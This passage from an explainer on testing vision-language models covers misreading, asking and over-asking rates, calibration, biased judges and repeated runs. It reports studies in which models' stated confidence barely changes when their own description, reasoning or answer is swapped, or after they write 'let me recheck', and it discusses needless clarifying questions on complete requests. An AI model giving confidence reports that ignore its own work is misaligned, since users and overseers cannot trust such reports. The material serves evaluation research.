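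An answer may also stay the same without the picture by coincidence. With three possible answers, a model that guesses afresh each time will repeat its first answer one time in three. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by degrading the picture gradually and requiring the answer to stay the same throughout. With five degraded versions, random guesses would all match the original answer only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Repeating the original test several times also helps, because a model that guesses at random may change its answer after a swap by chance.

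### The rates and a worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 complete requests and 100 incomplete ones that reviewers agreed needed a clarifying question. The model silently picks one reading for 90 of the incomplete requests, getting 35 right and 55 wrong, and asks about the other 10. It also asks needlessly about 4 of the complete requests.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
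| Misreading rate | 55 of 100 incomplete requests | 55% |
| Misreadings as a share of commitments | 55 of 90 | 61% |
| Asking rate | 10 of 100 incomplete requests | 10% |
| Over-asking rate | 4 of 100 complete requests | 4% |
| Right choice between answering and asking | (10 + 96) of 200 | 53% |

The misreading rate is the share of all incomplete requests that the model misreads. The share of its commitments (the requests it acts on without asking) that are wrong measures how far a user can trust the model once it has acted. The two can differ widely. If a model received 100 incomplete requests, asked about 80 and misread 12 of the other 20, its misreading rate would be 12 per cent, but 60 per cent of its commitments would be wrong.

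The 35 correct guesses are weak evidence that the model understood anything. If each request fits three objects equally well, random choice would get 30 of the 90 right on average, and 35 or more about one time in six.

The last measure in the table is what Riedler and colleagues call behavioural accuracy. A model that always asks never misreads anything, but it scores 50 per cent, because it also questions all 100 complete requests. That is slightly below the 53 per cent of the model that misreads more than half of the incomplete requests, yet many users would prefer it. If answering a question takes 1 unit of the user's time and patience, and a misreading wastes L units, the total losses are

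guessing model: 55L + 14  always asking: 200

Always asking is therefore better if a misreading does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a question. If only one request in ten is incomplete, the guessing model would on average misread 5.5 of every 100 requests and ask 4.6 questions, while the model that always asks would ask 100. Always asking would then be better only if a misreading did more than 17 times as much harm as a question.

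Testers should report how often the model asks on vague tasks and how often it asks on clear ones, because no single score captures both. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for agents, and reports the share of vague tasks on which a model asks and the share of clear tasks on which it responds directly. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, scored 85.6 per cent for asking on IN3's vague tasks and 83.95 per cent for choosing correctly between asking and answering on all tasks. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on the second measure. Neither study could use IN3 to count misreadings, because it has no reference answers.

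### Scoring stated confidence

A model could also state how sure it is, and a developer could have it ask a question whenever its confidence is low. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state one confidence for what they see and another for their reasoning, because expectations from language can mask doubt about the picture. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

c = 2vr / (v + r)

where v is the confidence in what the model saw and r the confidence in its reasoning. If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the combined score is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. Doubt about the picture therefore counts for more.

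Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether such scores depend on the work they are supposed to assess. The model described a picture, reasoned about a question, answered it and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and measured how much the rating changed. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the rating hardly changed in about 40 per cent of cases when they replaced the description and in 58 to 72 per cent when they replaced the answer. After VL-Calibration's training, these shares rose to 82–90 per cent for the description and 78–89 per cent for the answer.

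The results for the answer are more worrying, because a model that still has the picture might reasonably ignore a faulty description of it, but two different answers to a maths problem can't normally both be right. The model's expressions of doubt also had little effect. When Qwen3-VL-4B wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5 per cent of cases.

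Calibration error can miss this fault, because a model can score well just by reporting how often it is usually right. Yang and colleagues therefore propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score, which has two forms:

TGS-self = confidence with its own work − confidence with that work hidden

TGS-pair = confidence after correct work − confidence after flawed work

Both scores are averages over many questions. A score near zero means that the work barely affects confidence, and a negative score means that confidence changes in the wrong direction. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VL-Calibration had a calibration error of only 0.081, but its TGS-self was negative.

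These experiments used questions with one right answer, so they don't show how confidence responds to an incomplete instruction. A tester could run a similar test with the paired requests by subtracting the model's confidence on the incomplete version from its confidence on the complete one. If three computers fit equally well, confidence should fall to about a third. The tester has to ask how sure the model is that it chose the computer the user meant. Otherwise, the model may report high confidence because it is sure that the machine it chose is a laptop.

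### What can distort the results

**Models as judges.** In RACQUET, the judge that could also see the photographs agreed less with people than the text-only judge did. Testoni and colleagues suggest that it had trouble with the same ambiguities as the models it was judging.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. The judge that Riedler and colleagues used agreed with individual annotators on 89 to 91 per cent of replies. If a judge mislabelled one reply in ten, regardless of type, then in the worked example it would correctly identify 9 of the 10 justified questions but also mistake 9 of the 90 commitments for questions. The measured asking rate would be 18 per cent instead of 10, and the over-asking rate would be about 13 per cent instead of 4. A tester should therefore have people check a sample of each kind of reply and correct the rates accordingly.

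**Fixed answer options.** A list of options suggests interpretations that a model might not have thought of, and it usually stops the model from asking a clarifying question. Adding "unknown" as an option doesn't solve the problem. In *Seeing without Looking*, none of five models chose it when the picture was missing, although two chose it about 80 per cent of the time when the picture was full of noise.

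Free replies also cause problems. In TRIAD, a test with text, images and sound, Kang and colleagues found that hiding the options greatly lowered models' scores. Without options, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 4.6 per cent of the groups of related questions with all the input, 8.1 per cent from text alone and 12.4 per cent with only the image missing. All 14 models showed this odd pattern, while people did much better with all the input. The scoring may explain it, because Kang and colleagues counted empty, malformed and refused replies as wrong when models had all the input. If they excluded such replies from the other scores, the figures aren't comparable. A test of gap filling has to count clarifying questions and refusals separately, because treating them as wrong answers would penalise a model for being careful.

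**Simulated users.** A simulated user who knows the missing detail can answer any sensible question about it and is never misled by being asked, whereas real people may be. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study in which 180 people assessed responses from a language model, some of them wrong. People agreed with the faulty part of 66 per cent of the wrong responses when the model had asked clarifying questions first, and 57 per cent when it had not. They also reported 30 per cent of the errors when it had asked, compared with 38 per cent when it had not. With 180 wrong responses in each condition, differences of this size could still be chance. One possible explanation is that people take a question as a sign that the model has understood them.

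When a model asks a question, AM-Bench replaces its result with the average of three runs in which the same model had the complete instruction, so it doesn't need to simulate an answer. This is a reasonable estimate if the question was about the missing part and the user could answer it. But a model that asked permission for something unrelated would get the same credit, so the tester still needs a check like LHAW's.

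**Intentions invented by the tester.** The measured misreading rate depends on which objects the tester decides users meant. Suppose a model always chooses the largest computer. If the tester always marks a smaller one as the intended one, the measured rate is 100 per cent, but if real users mean the largest one 70 per cent of the time, the true rate is 30 per cent. Choosing the intended object at random gives every candidate an equal chance but still doesn't show how often the model would misread real users. Questions that people posted because they needed help, like those in HAERAE-Vision, are a better basis for that estimate, provided the tester doesn't discard the ambiguous ones.

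### Repeated runs and close variants

Running each request only once can't distinguish a reliable model from a lucky one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

The best five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and variant. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed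 it at least once in four tries.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, which doesn't measure gap filling, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. In a gap-filling test with pictures, a model may therefore choose the wrong computer because it misperceived the photograph on that run. Repeating the complete version as well as the incomplete one shows how often this happens. The date of a test also matters, because Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong, and scores from before and after such additions may not be comparable.

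The method of choosing each token also affects the results. In their main test, Testoni and colleagues always used the most probable next token. When they drew ten varied replies to each question, GPT-4o acknowledged the ambiguity in 48.8 per cent of them, compared with at most 43.3 per cent in the main test. Molmo 7B-D's share of high-risk replies fell from 17.1 to 13.2 per cent.

Repeating an ambiguous request shows how much a model's choice varies. A model that chooses the largest computer in all ten runs has a fixed preference, but switching between all three computers may indicate uncertainty that its answers don't express. A developer could use that switching as a signal that the model should ask for clarification. Small changes to the input, such as mirroring the image of the desk or replacing "computer" with "machine", would show whether the preference depends on details that shouldn't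 matter.

How a misreading rate of 55 per cent affects a user who repeats a request also depends on how the errors are spread. The model might misread the same 55 requests in 100 every time, or it might misread every request 55 per cent of the time. If a user picks one of the 100 requests at random and makes it four times, the chance of never being misread is 45 per cent in the first case and about 4 per cent in the second.
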